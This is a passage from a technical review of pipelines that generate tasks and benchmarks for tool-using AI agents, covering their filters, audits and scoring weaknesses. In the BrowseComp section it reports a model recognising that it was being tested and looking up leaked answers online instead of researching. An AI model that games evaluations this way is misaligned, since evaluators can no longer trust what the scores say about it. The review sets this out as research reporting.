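| Pass rate | 63.8% | 99.8% |
| Tool calls in the finished solution | 2.1 | 3.4 |
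| Tool steps used during generation | 34.3 | 20.0 |
| Language-model calls used during generation | 64.5 | 63.9 |

The two pass rates measure different things. ToolGrad fails only if no API it selects returns a usable response in any of the ten rounds, which leaves the sample empty. That happened in one of the 500 samples (0.2%). Zhou and colleagues don't define a pass for the baseline, but it presumably means the agent found a solution to the request. The baseline's agent has to satisfy a request that already exists, whereas ToolGrad can drop any API that fails and try another.

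ToolGrad's pass rate of 99.8% therefore shows that it nearly always ends up with some working calls, but not that the request matches them. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), who built a later pipeline of the same type, object in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* that ToolGrad's refinement may add complexity "without guaranteeing correctness".

Zhou and colleagues first removed badly documented APIs, then any that never returned a usable response within a budget of ten model calls. They don't state whether the baseline used the same cleaned-up library, which would have made its searches easier. The longer solutions aren't necessarily harder, because most of ToolGrad's training samples consist of calls that an agent can make in parallel.

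The drop in tool steps is better evidence of an advantage. Searching for a solution to an impossible request uses calls and produces nothing, and Zhou and colleagues found that the supplied tools could not satisfy some requests in ToolBench's test set. If the figures in the table are averages per attempt, the baseline used about 54 tool steps and 101 model calls for each sample that passed, compared with 20 and 64 for ToolGrad.

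When Zhou and colleagues increased the ToolGrad training set in stages from 100 to 2,000 samples, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model first rose and then fell. They suspect it fell because ToolGrad builds each sample without a record of the others and so keeps producing similar calls. DIVE's random seeds and toolsets are meant to prevent this repetition.

### What the discarded questions show

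If building backwards guaranteed good questions, a strong model should solve most of them. Yet DIVE's teacher reached the recorded answer on only 42% of the 114,000 questions. Chen and colleagues discarded the rest, and the failures alone can't show how many were faulty. Ignoring lucky guesses, the pass rate is the share of sound questions multiplied by the teacher's success rate on them, and very different values give the same product:

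| Share of questions that are sound | Teacher's success on sound questions | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 42% |
| 70% | 60% | 42% |
| 50% | 84% | 42% |

The filter discards about 66,000 good but difficult questions in the first row, while most of the questions it discards in the last row are faulty. More attempts by the same teacher don't show which questions are faulty, since it may fail every time both on a question that is too hard and on one whose recorded answer is wrong. One way to tell them apart is to give the solver hints from the reference solution, as Keren and colleagues do.

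The same uncertainty affects DIVE's repeated revisions. In a sample of 4,000 tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved 66.8% after one round, 51.1% after two and 41.2% after three. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to growing difficulty, and the solutions did get longer, from an average of 4.6 tool calls to 10.1. But each revision also adds conditions to the question, any of which may be wrong or ambiguous.

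Many of DIVE's unsolved questions may have faults that no solver can overcome. On 800 held-out DIVE questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.3%, Claude 4 Sonnet 44.8% and the trained 8-billion-parameter model 42.5%. On GAIA, the same models scored 80.3%, 63.7% and 61.2%. If difficulty were the only obstacle, Gemini 3 Pro should have been well ahead on DIVE's questions too. The small model was trained on the same tools, but that can't explain why the two large models scored almost the same.

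*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because people inspected both the tasks its filter kept and those it rejected. The pipeline covers 993 tools on 240 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. A model explores the tools by following likely links between them, and a model then writes a question from some of the results. In one example, the explorer looked up the registration records of amazon.com and netflix.com, and the question was which domain was registered first and by how many years.

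Another model then checked each of the 9,275 candidates against five conditions. A candidate needed an objectively checkable answer, exactly one correct answer, readable outputs, a realistic request and an accurate difficulty label. The 5,144 candidates that met all five became the dataset, so the filter removed about 45%.

For the audit, annotators examined 50 accepted and 50 rejected tasks in random order, without knowing which were which:

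| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction is clear enough to construct the calls | 84% | 64% |
| Exactly one answer is defensible | 82% | 66% |
| Tool outputs support every part of the recorded answer | 80% | 72% |
| All three | 78% | 38% |

The filter clearly helps, but if these rates hold for the full set, about 1,100 of the accepted tasks have at least one fault and about 1,600 of the rejected ones have none. Only about 60% of the candidates would then have been sound before filtering. These estimates are rough because they come from 50 tasks in each group. Some of the rejected tasks that seem sound may also have failed on realism or difficulty, which the three yes-or-no criteria don't cover.

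The third row of the audit is the hardest to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' claim that Firefly's method makes the recorded answers correct by construction. The tools did return the stored outputs, but a model chose which outputs to use and turned them into an answer, and it could copy a detail from the input or miscalculate. In the domain example, the model had to calculate the three-year gap from the two dates because no tool returned it.

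Firefly's test scores show the same kind of ceiling as DIVE's. Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their tasks. With 16 tries at each of 200 held-out tasks, it solved 57% of them at least once. Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger model, also solved 57%, although Lu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model failed the remaining tasks because of its size. Faulty tasks probably account for part of the shortfall, since the held-out tasks passed through the same imperfect filter.

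### When another answer also fits

The audit's second row concerns questions that may have more than one correct answer, a fault that is hard to avoid when a question is written from its answer. To write the question about Halvorsen Timber, the model looked up only that company and found that it joined the Oslo exchange in 2011 and grew by 3% in 2023. The answer is unique only if no other timber company fits that description, and the model never checked the others. A recorded search can show that *a* satisfies a condition, but showing that nothing else does usually takes a much wider search.

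*TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), another pipeline that starts from answers, makes questions harder by replacing a name with a description. In the paper's example, "Interstellar's director?" becomes a question about who directed the science fiction film released on 7 November 2014. Disney's *Big Hero 6*, about a young robotics inventor, opened in American cinemas on the same day. An agent that named its directors would answer the question as written but be marked wrong, because the reference answer is Christopher Nolan.

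People checked 60 of TaskCraft's simplest questions and found that 83.3% had a single answer. Firefly's accepted tasks scored 82% on nearly the same criterion, so about one question in six in each sample could have another answer.

Adding conditions can exclude the competing answers, but it makes the question less natural, as the Stanford example shows, and adds details that can go out of date. DIVE runs its tools against live services, and once the scientist's citation count passes 66,000, the description no longer fits the intended person.

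Firefly avoids this problem by saving every response from the exploration. During training and testing, a simulator replays those responses, giving priority to the ones that support the recorded answer. It can also adapt a saved response if the agent's call differs only in a minor detail. But calls unlike any saved one return an error, even if the real tool would have answered them. Lu and colleagues found that 34.7% of calls during evaluation ended this way, though many were probably mistakes by the agent. About 24% of the calls in successful attempts departed from the reference, so agents can succeed without following it exactly, but the simulator may still block some valid approaches.

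Even a reliable grader can reject a valid answer if a question has more than one. DIVE uses two models to compare each response with the recorded answer and counts the response as correct only if both agree that it matches. People checked 200 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them. But the graders only check whether a response matches the recorded answer, so they would mark *Big Hero 6*'s directors wrong if the recorded answer were Christopher Nolan, even if both answers fit the question.

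### Questions that need no tools

Even a question with a single correct answer may not require an agent to use its tools. Most language models can name the director of *Interstellar* from memory, for example. Such a question measures what the model remembers when used in a test, and in training it rewards the agent for answering without looking anything up, which is a bad habit because questions about current information, such as today's share price, require a lookup. Reverse construction doesn't prevent this, because the solver may already know the answer that the question's maker found with a tool.

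Shi and colleagues filter out such questions by making two attempts at each. An agent with tools gets a limited number of steps, for instance three, and a language model without tools answers directly. A third model compares the responses with the recorded answer:

| | Agent with tools succeeds | Agent with tools fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model without tools succeeds | Discard | Discard |
| Model without tools fails | Keep | Discard |

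This test is sensible and easy to run, but its result depends on which models are used. A question that one model can't answer from memory may be easy for a newer one. Like DIVE's filter, the bottom right cell mixes questions that are too hard with faulty ones. The filter also doesn't catch everything, since the human check found information leakage in seven of 60 questions (11.7%).

Shi and colleagues test longer questions less strictly. They take a question that has already passed the test and replace a name in it with a description, as with *Interstellar*, then repeat this to add more steps. A language model checks that each new description fits the name and that the substitution makes sense, and the pipeline removes questions whose answers a model can easily infer, but no agent attempts the extended questions.

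This saves time and allows TaskCraft to produce questions that its own agent can't solve, but it also removes the strongest evidence that a question works. People checked 48 extended questions and found that 82.3% were valid extensions. A language model could easily approve the *Interstellar* example because the description fits the film. Only a search for other releases would reveal the problem.

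### Questions that look like a test

Human writers also worked backwards from known answers to create BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,266 questions for web-browsing agents. They aimed for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The questions often list obscure conditions that lead to one short answer, much like DIVE's question about the Stanford scientist. Few people ask for information this way, so an agent may be able to recognise such a question as part of a test. If material about the test is online, the agent can then look for the answer there instead of doing the research.

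Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction related to this problem. In March 2026, the month after the model's release, Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores after developing a better method for detecting unintended solutions. The new method flagged three more such solutions in the best single-agent run, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic referred readers to an article on "eval awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested.

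In the multi-agent run, the new method flagged 11 cases. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, so the unintended solutions had made little difference to it.

The correction notice doesn't give the number of cases in which the model recognised the test, or establish that it did so from the style of the questions. A model may recognise a famous benchmark for other reasons, such as copies of its questions on the web. But the style is easy to reproduce. BrowseComp is one of the 22 sources of DIVE's example questions, and the model that writes DIVE's questions gets a few of the examples each time.

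## TASTE: a customer-service benchmark built from sampled tool sequences

TASTE, which Keren and colleagues released in May 2026 and have since revised, starts from a solution to make its tasks varied, whereas the pipelines in the last two sections do so to ensure that every task has a solution. Authors who write a customer's story first and then work out the tool calls never look at the full range of tool combinations, and Keren and colleagues argue that the resulting benchmarks test only a few. TASTE samples sequences of tool names, selects a varied set and has a language model write a customer-service task around each one. A final-state check grades the agent.

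TASTE extends *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent serves a customer played by a language model. τ²-Bench keeps the airline and retail domains of τ-bench and adds a telecom domain where the customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through a repair. By 2026 the best models had nearly mastered τ²-Bench. Sierra, which built the benchmark, reports that frontier models routinely score above 80% on all three domains, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page lists it as saturated.

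The counts support the complaint that the tasks lack variety. The 50 airline tasks have only 30 distinct reference sequences, which contain 24 different runs of three consecutive tools.

The telecom tasks don't fit this explanation, though, because Barres and colleagues didn't write them as stories. They defined small faults, each with a function that creates the fault, tool calls that fix it and an assertion that tests the repair. For example, one function turns airplane mode on, a tool call turns it off, and the assertion checks that the phone has service. A program combined these pieces into 2,285 tasks and confirmed that each was solved once all the fixes had run and not before, which is some evidence that the fixes are necessary as well as sufficient. Although these tasks were built backwards from solutions, the 114 in the standard test contain only 57 different pairs of consecutive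 tools, so the method doesn't produce variety unless the solutions themselves vary.

### Sampling sequences that make sense

Picking tools at random produces varied sequences, but most make no sense, such as one that changes a reservation just after cancelling it. TASTE learns to avoid these by having a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether a sequence could arise in a realistic conversation.

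The sampler chooses each tool by looking at the two before it, which form the context. It keeps two tables of counts. *C*⁺ records how often each tool followed that context in plausible sequences, and *C*⁻ records how often the judge singled it out as a fault there. The sampler turns each table into smoothed shares:

*S*±(tool) = (*C*±(tool) + 0.1) ÷ (total of *C*± for this context + 0.1 × number of tools)

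It then picks the next tool with probability

*P*(tool) ∝ (*S*⁺(tool) ÷ *S*⁻(tool)^λ)^*T*

The weight λ controls how much the negative evidence counts, and Keren and colleagues set it to 1. They call *T* a temperature and lower it from 3 towards 1 during training, although in this formula a higher *T* makes the highest-scoring options more likely to be chosen.

Suppose an airline has only three tools that could follow `get_reservation` and `cancel_reservation`, and the sampler has seen ten examples of each kind. With *T* = 1, the chances are:

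| Next tool | Plausible count | Implausible count | *S*⁺ ÷ *S*⁻ | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_flights` | 6 | 2 | 2.90 | 70.5% |
| `book_flight` | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 24.3% |
| `change_flight` | 1 | 5 | 0.22 | 5.2% |

With the plausible counts alone, `change_flight` would have a chance of about 11%, so the negative evidence halves it. At *T* = 1.5, the setting used for the final pool of sequences, the chance drops below 2%.

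Keren and colleagues filled the tables with the original benchmark's sequences and then ran 3,000 rounds of sampling and judging. They measured how many airline sequences the judge accepted at different stages:

| Sampler | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Uniform choice of tools | 6.7% |
| Original sequences, no training | 16.7% |
| Fully trained | 86.7% |

The improvement is large, but the percentages match samples of 30 sequences (2, 5 and 26 accepted). If that was the sample size, some of the smaller gains reported for individual design choices amount to three sequences. Verdicts from a language-model judge were used both to train the sampler and to score it, so the last figure mainly shows that the sampler learned to produce sequences the judge accepts. The judge is instructed to err towards acceptance and to reject a sequence only for a specific flaw.

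The sampler has a context of two tools, so it can't take into account a cancellation three steps back. It also samples tools before their arguments are chosen, so it can't distinguish a change to a cancelled reservation from a change to the customer's other booking.

To test the simpler approach of asking a strong model for the sequences, Keren and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna write 100 for the airline and compared them with 100 from the sampler, matched for length. Luna produced 56 distinct sequences and the sampler produced 68. Luna used the individual tools more evenly but repeated the same combinations more often. Nobody checked how many sequences in either set were plausible, so some of the sampler's extra variety may come from implausible ones.

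### Selecting a varied set

TASTE draws a pool of 2,000 sequences from the trained sampler and groups similar ones into clusters, one for each task the benchmark needs. The airline domain needs 50 tasks, and retail and telecom need 114 each. TASTE keeps the most central sequence in each cluster, the one with the smallest total distance to the others. If the judge rejects that sequence, TASTE uses the next closest.

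The distance between two sequences is the cheapest way to edit one into the other. Adding or removing a call costs 1. Swapping one tool for another costs 0.33 if both read or both write and their names begin with the same word, 0.66 if the names begin differently, and 1 if one tool reads and the other writes. For example:

- `get_reservation_details`, `search_direct_flight`, `book_reservation`
- `get_reservation_details`, `search_onestop_flight`, `cancel_reservation`

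Substituting one search for the other adds 0.33 to the distance and substituting one final call for the other adds 0.66, for a total of 0.99. An ordinary edit distance would be 2. These weights are a rough guide to meaning, since replacing a booking with a cancellation, its opposite, adds less to the distance than dropping a lookup.

The finished benchmark covers far more combinations than the original:

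| Original → TASTE | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calls in the reference | 2.8 → 11.4 | 4.8 → 10.7 | 4.5 → 6.5 |
| Distinct runs of three tools | 24 → 333 | 92 → 418 | 86 → 365 |
| Share of runs that are distinct (lengths two to six) | 37% → 78% | 39% → 65% | 38% → 71% |
| Average edit distance between tasks | 3.8 → 8.4 | 4.9 → 7.1 | 4.3 → 5.5 |

The bottom row is the weakest evidence. Longer sequences can differ by more edits, and TASTE uses the same distance to choose its tasks, so part of any gain on this measure is expected. The share of distinct runs is more convincing, because longer sequences would normally contain more repetition.

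Many of the original references also omit lookups, so they look shorter than the work they require. Keren and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the shortest successful attempt at each task, or the reference if no attempt succeeded. The share of distinct runs still rose in every domain (from 43% to 80% for the airline), but the edit distance for telecom rose by only 6%.

More tool combinations do not always produce more kinds of request. In one retail task, the sampled sequence contained the call that lists product categories three times, so the writer had to invent reasons for the repeats. In the plain version of the task, the customer asks for the list, asks again later to make sure she missed nothing, and asks a third time because she accidentally closed it. A final-state check ignores these lookups.

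### Writing each task and making it harder

Gemini 3 Flash turns each tool sequence into a "base" task. It invents a customer and a situation, fills in the tool calls' arguments and writes a step-by-step script for the simulated customer. It then creates the database records that the calls need. Fixed rules check that the records exist and the calls run, and a language model checks for conflicts with company policy. An agent then attempts the task with hints. The pipeline repairs or rewrites tasks that fail, and after repeated failures it tries another sequence from the same cluster.

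Gemini 3 Pro then hardens the task in three steps. It plans at least one trap for every call that changes the database, adds decoy records, and rewrites the customer's script, leaving the reference calls and their arguments unchanged. If the hardened task keeps failing the checks, the pipeline tries a milder rewrite, and if that also fails, it keeps the base task.

In the base version of one airline task, Liam Cohen gives his reservation numbers when asked, names the flights he wants, pays with the card on file and requests a $50 certificate for a delay. In the hardened version, he won't give the numbers and has a second, similar booking to Newark. He also insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile, claims a membership tier he doesn't hold and demands $150 because three people were supposedly delayed.

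Real customers misremember things and ask for more than they are entitled to, so an agent should be able to handle this. But a benchmark made up entirely of such customers measures resistance to pressure at least as much as skill with tools.

*τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) dealt with saturation differently, by adding a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the tasks at launch, and only about 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. The difficulty comes from the material and doesn't require a deceptive customer.

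### What the hint test establishes

The agent that tries out each task talks to the simulated customer. It gets the reference calls as hints so that it doesn't fail a sound task just because the task is hard. The calls are shuffled, and some of their arguments are blanked out. In the reported runs, this was 30% of each call's arguments, rounded up.

The weakness is that the hints can supply information missing from the request. In Dana Ruiz's task, where two flights tied for cheapest, a hint that reads `change_flight("R7K2", "318", ????)` would reveal which one the checker arbitrarily accepts. Passing shows that the request and hints together are enough to solve the task, but the agents that later take the benchmark get only the request.

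Keren and colleagues tested the method on tasks with known faults, using *τ-Bench Verified*, a corrected version of the airline and retail tasks from Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*. They labelled a task invalid if the correction changed a reference action or substantially rewrote the instruction, and valid if it changed nothing. In the results, precision is the share of accepted tasks that are valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks accepted:

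| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (invalid) | 50 (8) | 86 (9) |
| Precision with the hint test | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Precision if every task is accepted | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The third row follows from the counts, since 42 of the 50 airline tasks and 77 of the 86 retail tasks were valid to begin with. A test that accepted every task would have a precision of 84% on airline and about 90% on retail.

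The hint test is still useful. The figures imply that it rejected all eight invalid airline tasks and seven of the nine invalid retail tasks, along with about a fifth of the valid ones. But 17 invalid tasks is a very small sample. A test that caught only 70% of invalid airline tasks on average would still catch all eight about 6% of the time.

Keren and colleagues conclude that any task that passes is "almost certainly valid", which assumes that faults are as rare among generated tasks as among these human-written ones. If 40% of the generated candidates were faulty, roughly the rate that the audit of Firefly's questions suggests, about one in eleven accepted tasks would be faulty at the same detection rates. The pipeline also repairs and resubmits failed tasks, so a faulty task gets several chances to pass.

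The labels are doubtful too. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline tasks had under-specified instructions, and estimated that errors in the data capped scores at roughly 70%. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the original airline tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues found problems in 25. These counts differ from eight partly because they rest on different versions of the tasks and different standards. Still, if some of the tasks labelled valid were faulty, the true precision was below 1.0.

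Keren and colleagues also read the 15 finished tasks that no agent had solved (one airline, seven retail and seven telecom) and found them all valid. This is reassuring, because impossible tasks should end up in that group. But a task with an arbitrary answer, like Dana's, may not end up there, because some agents will pass it by luck. It would then be among the 263 tasks that at least one agent solved, which nobody had reason to inspect.

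### Validating by replay instead

*Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, an earlier method that relies more on replay. TRACE starts with a question from an existing benchmark such as GAIA. An agent explores ways to make it harder, records what it does and writes a new question to fit the recording. A validator then repeats every step, compares the results with the recorded ones and reviews the logic of the whole solution.

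One GAIA question asks for the volume of a fish bag calculated in a student paper about feeding a dragon. TRACE turned it into an optimisation problem about how many kilograms of fish a set of "optimally designed" metal containers could carry, given 5 square metres of sheet metal and a limit of 80 kg per container. Replaying the calculation confirms the arithmetic, but the validator has to judge whether the wording leads only to that calculation, since a reader has to guess what the design is supposed to optimise.

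TRACE also has an agent attempt each question without seeing the recorded solution, but it does this to remove questions that are too easy. It discards a question if the agent reliably succeeds without hints, whereas TASTE keeps a task if its agent succeeds with them. The filter removed 42 questions in each of two rounds, including the ones with the best evidence that they could be solved from their wording.

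GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 45.5% on GAIA to 26.0% after one round and 17.4% after two. Its answers also grew longer, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of real difficulty, but a model may also write at length about a question with no clear answer. The same Qwen model proposed, built and validated the questions, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts may remain without a full human review.

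### How much of the fall comes from hardening

Keren and colleagues ran six agents on the corrected τ²-Bench and on their own tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash as the simulated customer, the success rates were:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 21% | 79% → 36% | 35% → 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
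| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |
| Qwen 32B | 50% → 13% | 48% → 27% | 40% → 38% |

They repeated the test with GPT-5.2 as the customer for every agent except Claude. Across both customers, Gemini 3 Flash lost between 32% and 53% of its original score, depending on the domain. Claude lost between 11% and 19%. DeepSeek's retail score did not change with the Gemini customer, and Qwen's telecom score rose from 28% to 31% with the GPT customer.

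The results have no error bars, and some of the changes are too small to interpret. If we treat each set of 50 airline tasks as a sample, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. Gemini 3 Flash's 38-point fall is nearly four times that, but Claude's 8-point fall is smaller than the standard error.

Changing the simulated customer can affect scores as much as changing the tasks. On the original retail tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 92% when Gemini played the customer and 69% when GPT-5.2 did. Barres and colleagues had already found that their simulated customer made errors that prevented success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. The hardened scripts require the customer to lie, resist and give way at the right moments, which probably leads to more such errors, and these count against the agent.

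The drop in success rates combines the effects of new sequences and deliberate hardening. To measure the effect of hardening, Keren and colleagues compared two agents' results on base and hardened airline and retail tasks. Hardening by Gemini 3 lowered success rates by 36% to 55%. Gemini 3 Flash's total drop from the original benchmark was 53% on airline tasks and 50% on retail tasks with the same customer, so hardening alone could account for most of it.

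A smaller experiment on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps and there is no simulated customer, gives scores for all three kinds of task:

| Agent | Original | Base | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

The new sequences didn't make these tasks harder. Three of the four agents did better on the base tasks than on the originals, and all the added difficulty came from the hardening. The comparison is rough because it uses one run per agent and only 24 original tasks. TASTE's base tasks are also meant to be unambiguous, which may hide the difficulty of an unusual sequence.

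Within the customer-service benchmark, agents did 30% worse on longer tasks and 43% worse on tasks with a larger share of calls that change the database. Keren and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the sequences themselves control difficulty. But both kinds of task also got more traps, because the hardening prompt specifies two or three tricks for a task of three to five calls and five to seven for a task of eleven or more, and it requires a trap for every call that changes the database. Hardening the original τ²-Bench tasks in the same way would show how much difficulty the new sequences add.

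### Gemini models at every stage

Gemini 3 Flash judged the sequences, wrote the base tasks and tested them with hints, and Gemini 3 Pro made them harder. This could favour Gemini agents, since the benchmark keeps only tasks that Gemini 3 Flash can solve with hints. It could also hurt them if Gemini 3 Pro tends to produce traps that catch similar models.

The ranking changed on the new tasks. With Gemini playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash beat Claude by 21 points on the original retail tasks and lost to it by 10 on the new ones. The two tied on the original airline tasks, and Claude led by 30 points on the new ones. Claude may simply be better at checking what customers tell it, which is what the traps test. The ranking also depends on which model plays the customer. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 15 points with Gemini as the customer and lost by 22 with GPT as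 the customer.

Keren and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 as the hardener, but it lowered success rates by only 16% to 37%, much less than Gemini 3 did, so they chose Gemini 3. The trial shows that the benchmark's difficulty depends on which model hardens the tasks. They did not vary the rest of the pipeline, and they caution that "sensitivity to the base-task generator and verifier remains to be established."

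In the AppWorld experiment, where GPT-5.4 wrote the base tasks, hardening lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 40.5% and Claude's by 34.9%. The gap between them was much wider on the airline tasks, where their scores were 53% and 11% lower than on the original benchmark. The two settings differ too much to attribute this difference to which model wrote the tasks. To test that, someone would have to give the same tool sequences to models from several companies, have each write, check and harden its own version of the benchmark, and see whether the agents rank in the same order on every version.

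## OS-Genesis: instructions written after exploring an app

TASTE starts from a list of named tools, but a phone app has buttons, menus and text fields instead, and often the only way to learn what one of them does is to try it. A model that writes tasks from an app's opening screen has to guess what the other screens contain. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, December 2024) proposed exploring the app first and writing the instructions afterwards.

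### From one click to a larger goal

The explorer is a program that works through the clickable elements of an Android emulator or a Chrome browser. It follows fixed rules, except that GPT-4o makes up text for input fields. It stores each step as a screenshot from before the action, the action itself and a screenshot from after it. GPT-4o then describes the step as a small task and proposes a larger goal that the step could serve. Sun and colleagues give the example of a click that opens a dropdown menu:

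| Stage | Content | Did the explorer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded step | Screen with the menu closed, a click, screen with the menu open | Yes |
| Small task | "Click the dropdown to display options" | Yes |
| Larger goal | "Configure application settings" | No |

The small task resembles a goal from hindsight relabelling, since it describes an outcome the action produced. The larger goal goes beyond the recording, because configuring the settings requires choosing an option and perhaps saving it, and the explorer only opened the menu. The option might require a login, or the menu might have nothing to do with settings.

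The pipeline loses the guarantee at this step. Replaying the click shows only that the menu opens, so GPT-4o has to attempt the larger goal from scratch, and its attempt becomes the training trajectory. The survey by Li and colleagues lists OS-Genesis under reverse synthesis, but from this step on the pipeline works forwards, from a goal to an attempted solution.

Many attempts fail. GPT-4o solved only 23.7% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test of everyday tasks in real Android apps, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete trajectories make up a large proportion of their data. They keep these trajectories because a failed attempt can still contain useful steps. GPT-4o scores each one from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence, using the step descriptions and the last three screenshots, and training then draws trajectories in proportion to their scores:

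*P*(trajectory) = its score ÷ the sum of all scores

The score reduces the influence of failed trajectories but doesn't remove them. If 60 of 100 trajectories score 2 and 40 score 5, the lower-scoring ones still supply 37.5% of the training samples. The scores match human ratings fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.81 on mobile tasks and 0.80 on web tasks. Keeping only complete trajectories slightly improved performance on tasks that require planning but hurt it on single steps.

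### An early comparison with task-first data

For the main baseline, GPT-4o wrote instructions from an app's opening screen and some example tasks, then attempted them. A second baseline added more instructions modelled on the first set. OS-Genesis and the first baseline each supplied 1,000 trajectories, and the second supplied 1,500. These are the success rates for Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open-weight model that can read screenshots:

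| Training data | AndroidWorld | AndroidControl, overall goal only | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 28.9% | 7.5% |
| Task-first | 6.3% | 38.8% | 7.1% |
| Task-first, extended | 9.8% | 39.4% | 5.4% |
| OS-Genesis | 17.4% | 44.5% | 10.8% |

AndroidControl compares each predicted action with a human's recorded action, whereas the other two benchmarks test whether the agent completes the task. OS-Genesis did best on all three, but sometimes by only a few tasks. On WebArena, which uses working copies of websites, it solved 26 of 241 tasks, compared with 18 for the untrained model.

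The AndroidWorld result looks weaker in a later test. In *HATS*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the released OS-Genesis models on their own setup and rebuilt the task-first baselines. With Qwen2-VL-7B, OS-Genesis scored 11.5% and the better baseline 10.4%, a gap of about one task. With two other small models, OS-Genesis led by 3.4 and 8.6 points. HATS is a rival method, and its baselines may differ from the originals, but the size of the advantage depends on the setup.

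The comparison tests the value of exploring an app before writing instructions, not the value of knowing a solution, because GPT-4o had to attempt the instructions from both methods. Exploration gave the writer more material. OS-Genesis's mobile instructions averaged 18 words, about as many as human-written ones, while the baseline's averaged fewer than 10. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) also reports that agents complete tasks more often when the writer has explored the app.

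Sun and colleagues then had GPT-4o attempt 500 human-written instructions for the same apps. Agents trained on those attempts did worse than agents trained on the same amount of OS-Genesis data. Agents trained on human demonstrations did best, and those trained on OS-Genesis data reached a little over 80% of their average success rate. Goals that GPT-4o can make progress on may therefore be more useful for training than goals people think of.

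### Rewriting an instruction until it reproduces the clicks

Shao and colleagues try to restore the link between instruction and recording. They select a coherent run of explored actions, write an instruction for it and give that instruction to an agent. They measure recall, the share of recorded actions for which the agent performs an equivalent action. If recall is below 0.7, a model adds the missing details to the instruction and the agent tries again.

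On a 20-task subset of AndroidWorld, average recall was 0.26 with the first instruction and 0.40 after three rounds of rewriting. These low scores show how little of a recording a one-sentence description can preserve. They don't prove that an instruction is bad, because the agent may have made mistakes or skipped clicks that the task didn't need.

The rewriting also turns goals into step-by-step instructions. One instruction began as a request to delete two audio recordings. By the third round, it specified which bookmark icon to tap, when to scroll, where to double-tap and which bin icon to press. EnvFactory tried to eliminate such over-specified requests, but here the quality check encourages them. Agents trained on HATS data still scored 22.6% to 24.4% on AndroidWorld, much better than the OS-Genesis models, though HATS also changed how the explorer chooses its actions.

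### SEE: joining recorded steps into long paths

*SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the recorded steps in the solution. It builds a map of each app in which the points are screens and the arrows are actions that led from one screen to another. A language model receives descriptions of several sampled screens, arranges them into subgoals and writes an overall instruction. A search program then finds the shortest recorded route between consecutive subgoals and joins the routes. The trajectories average 14.8 steps, compared with 6.4 for OS-Genesis.

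Every arrow in a path comes from a recorded action, but the explorer may never have performed the whole sequence. The map treats a shopping cart as the same screen before and after someone adds an item. This avoids near-duplicate screens but discards information that later steps may need. A checkout button recorded with an item in the cart might do nothing when the cart is empty. The guarantee from replay therefore doesn't cover a path assembled from different runs.

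Some arrows are also wrong. After each action, a model checks whether the result makes sense. A separate model that audited about 500 arrows judged 27.1% incorrect without this check and 9.1% with it. In a larger sample of about 1,000, the rates were 29.6% and 11.1%. If errors occurred independently at the rates found with the check, only 17% to 24% of 15-step paths would have no wrong arrows. The real share could be higher or lower, since paths reuse some arrows more than others and the auditor makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues don't report running the finished paths from start to finish, which would show how many work.

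When Qwen3-VL-4B was given only the overall goal, training on these paths raised its share of correct steps on AndroidControl from 60.1% to 67.8%. UI-Genie-7B, a model already trained for phone use, gained only 1.5 points. Neither experiment compared SEE data with an equal amount of other training data, so the source of the gains is unclear.

### AgentSynth: merging easy subtasks into a hard task

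Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, published at ICLR 2026, obtain a continuous recording by carrying out the whole chain on one simulated desktop:

1. A model receives a persona, such as a college student, and proposes an easy task.
2. An agent attempts it in at most ten steps.
3. A verifier model examines the screenshots. If the agent completed only part of the task, another model rewrites the description to match what it did.
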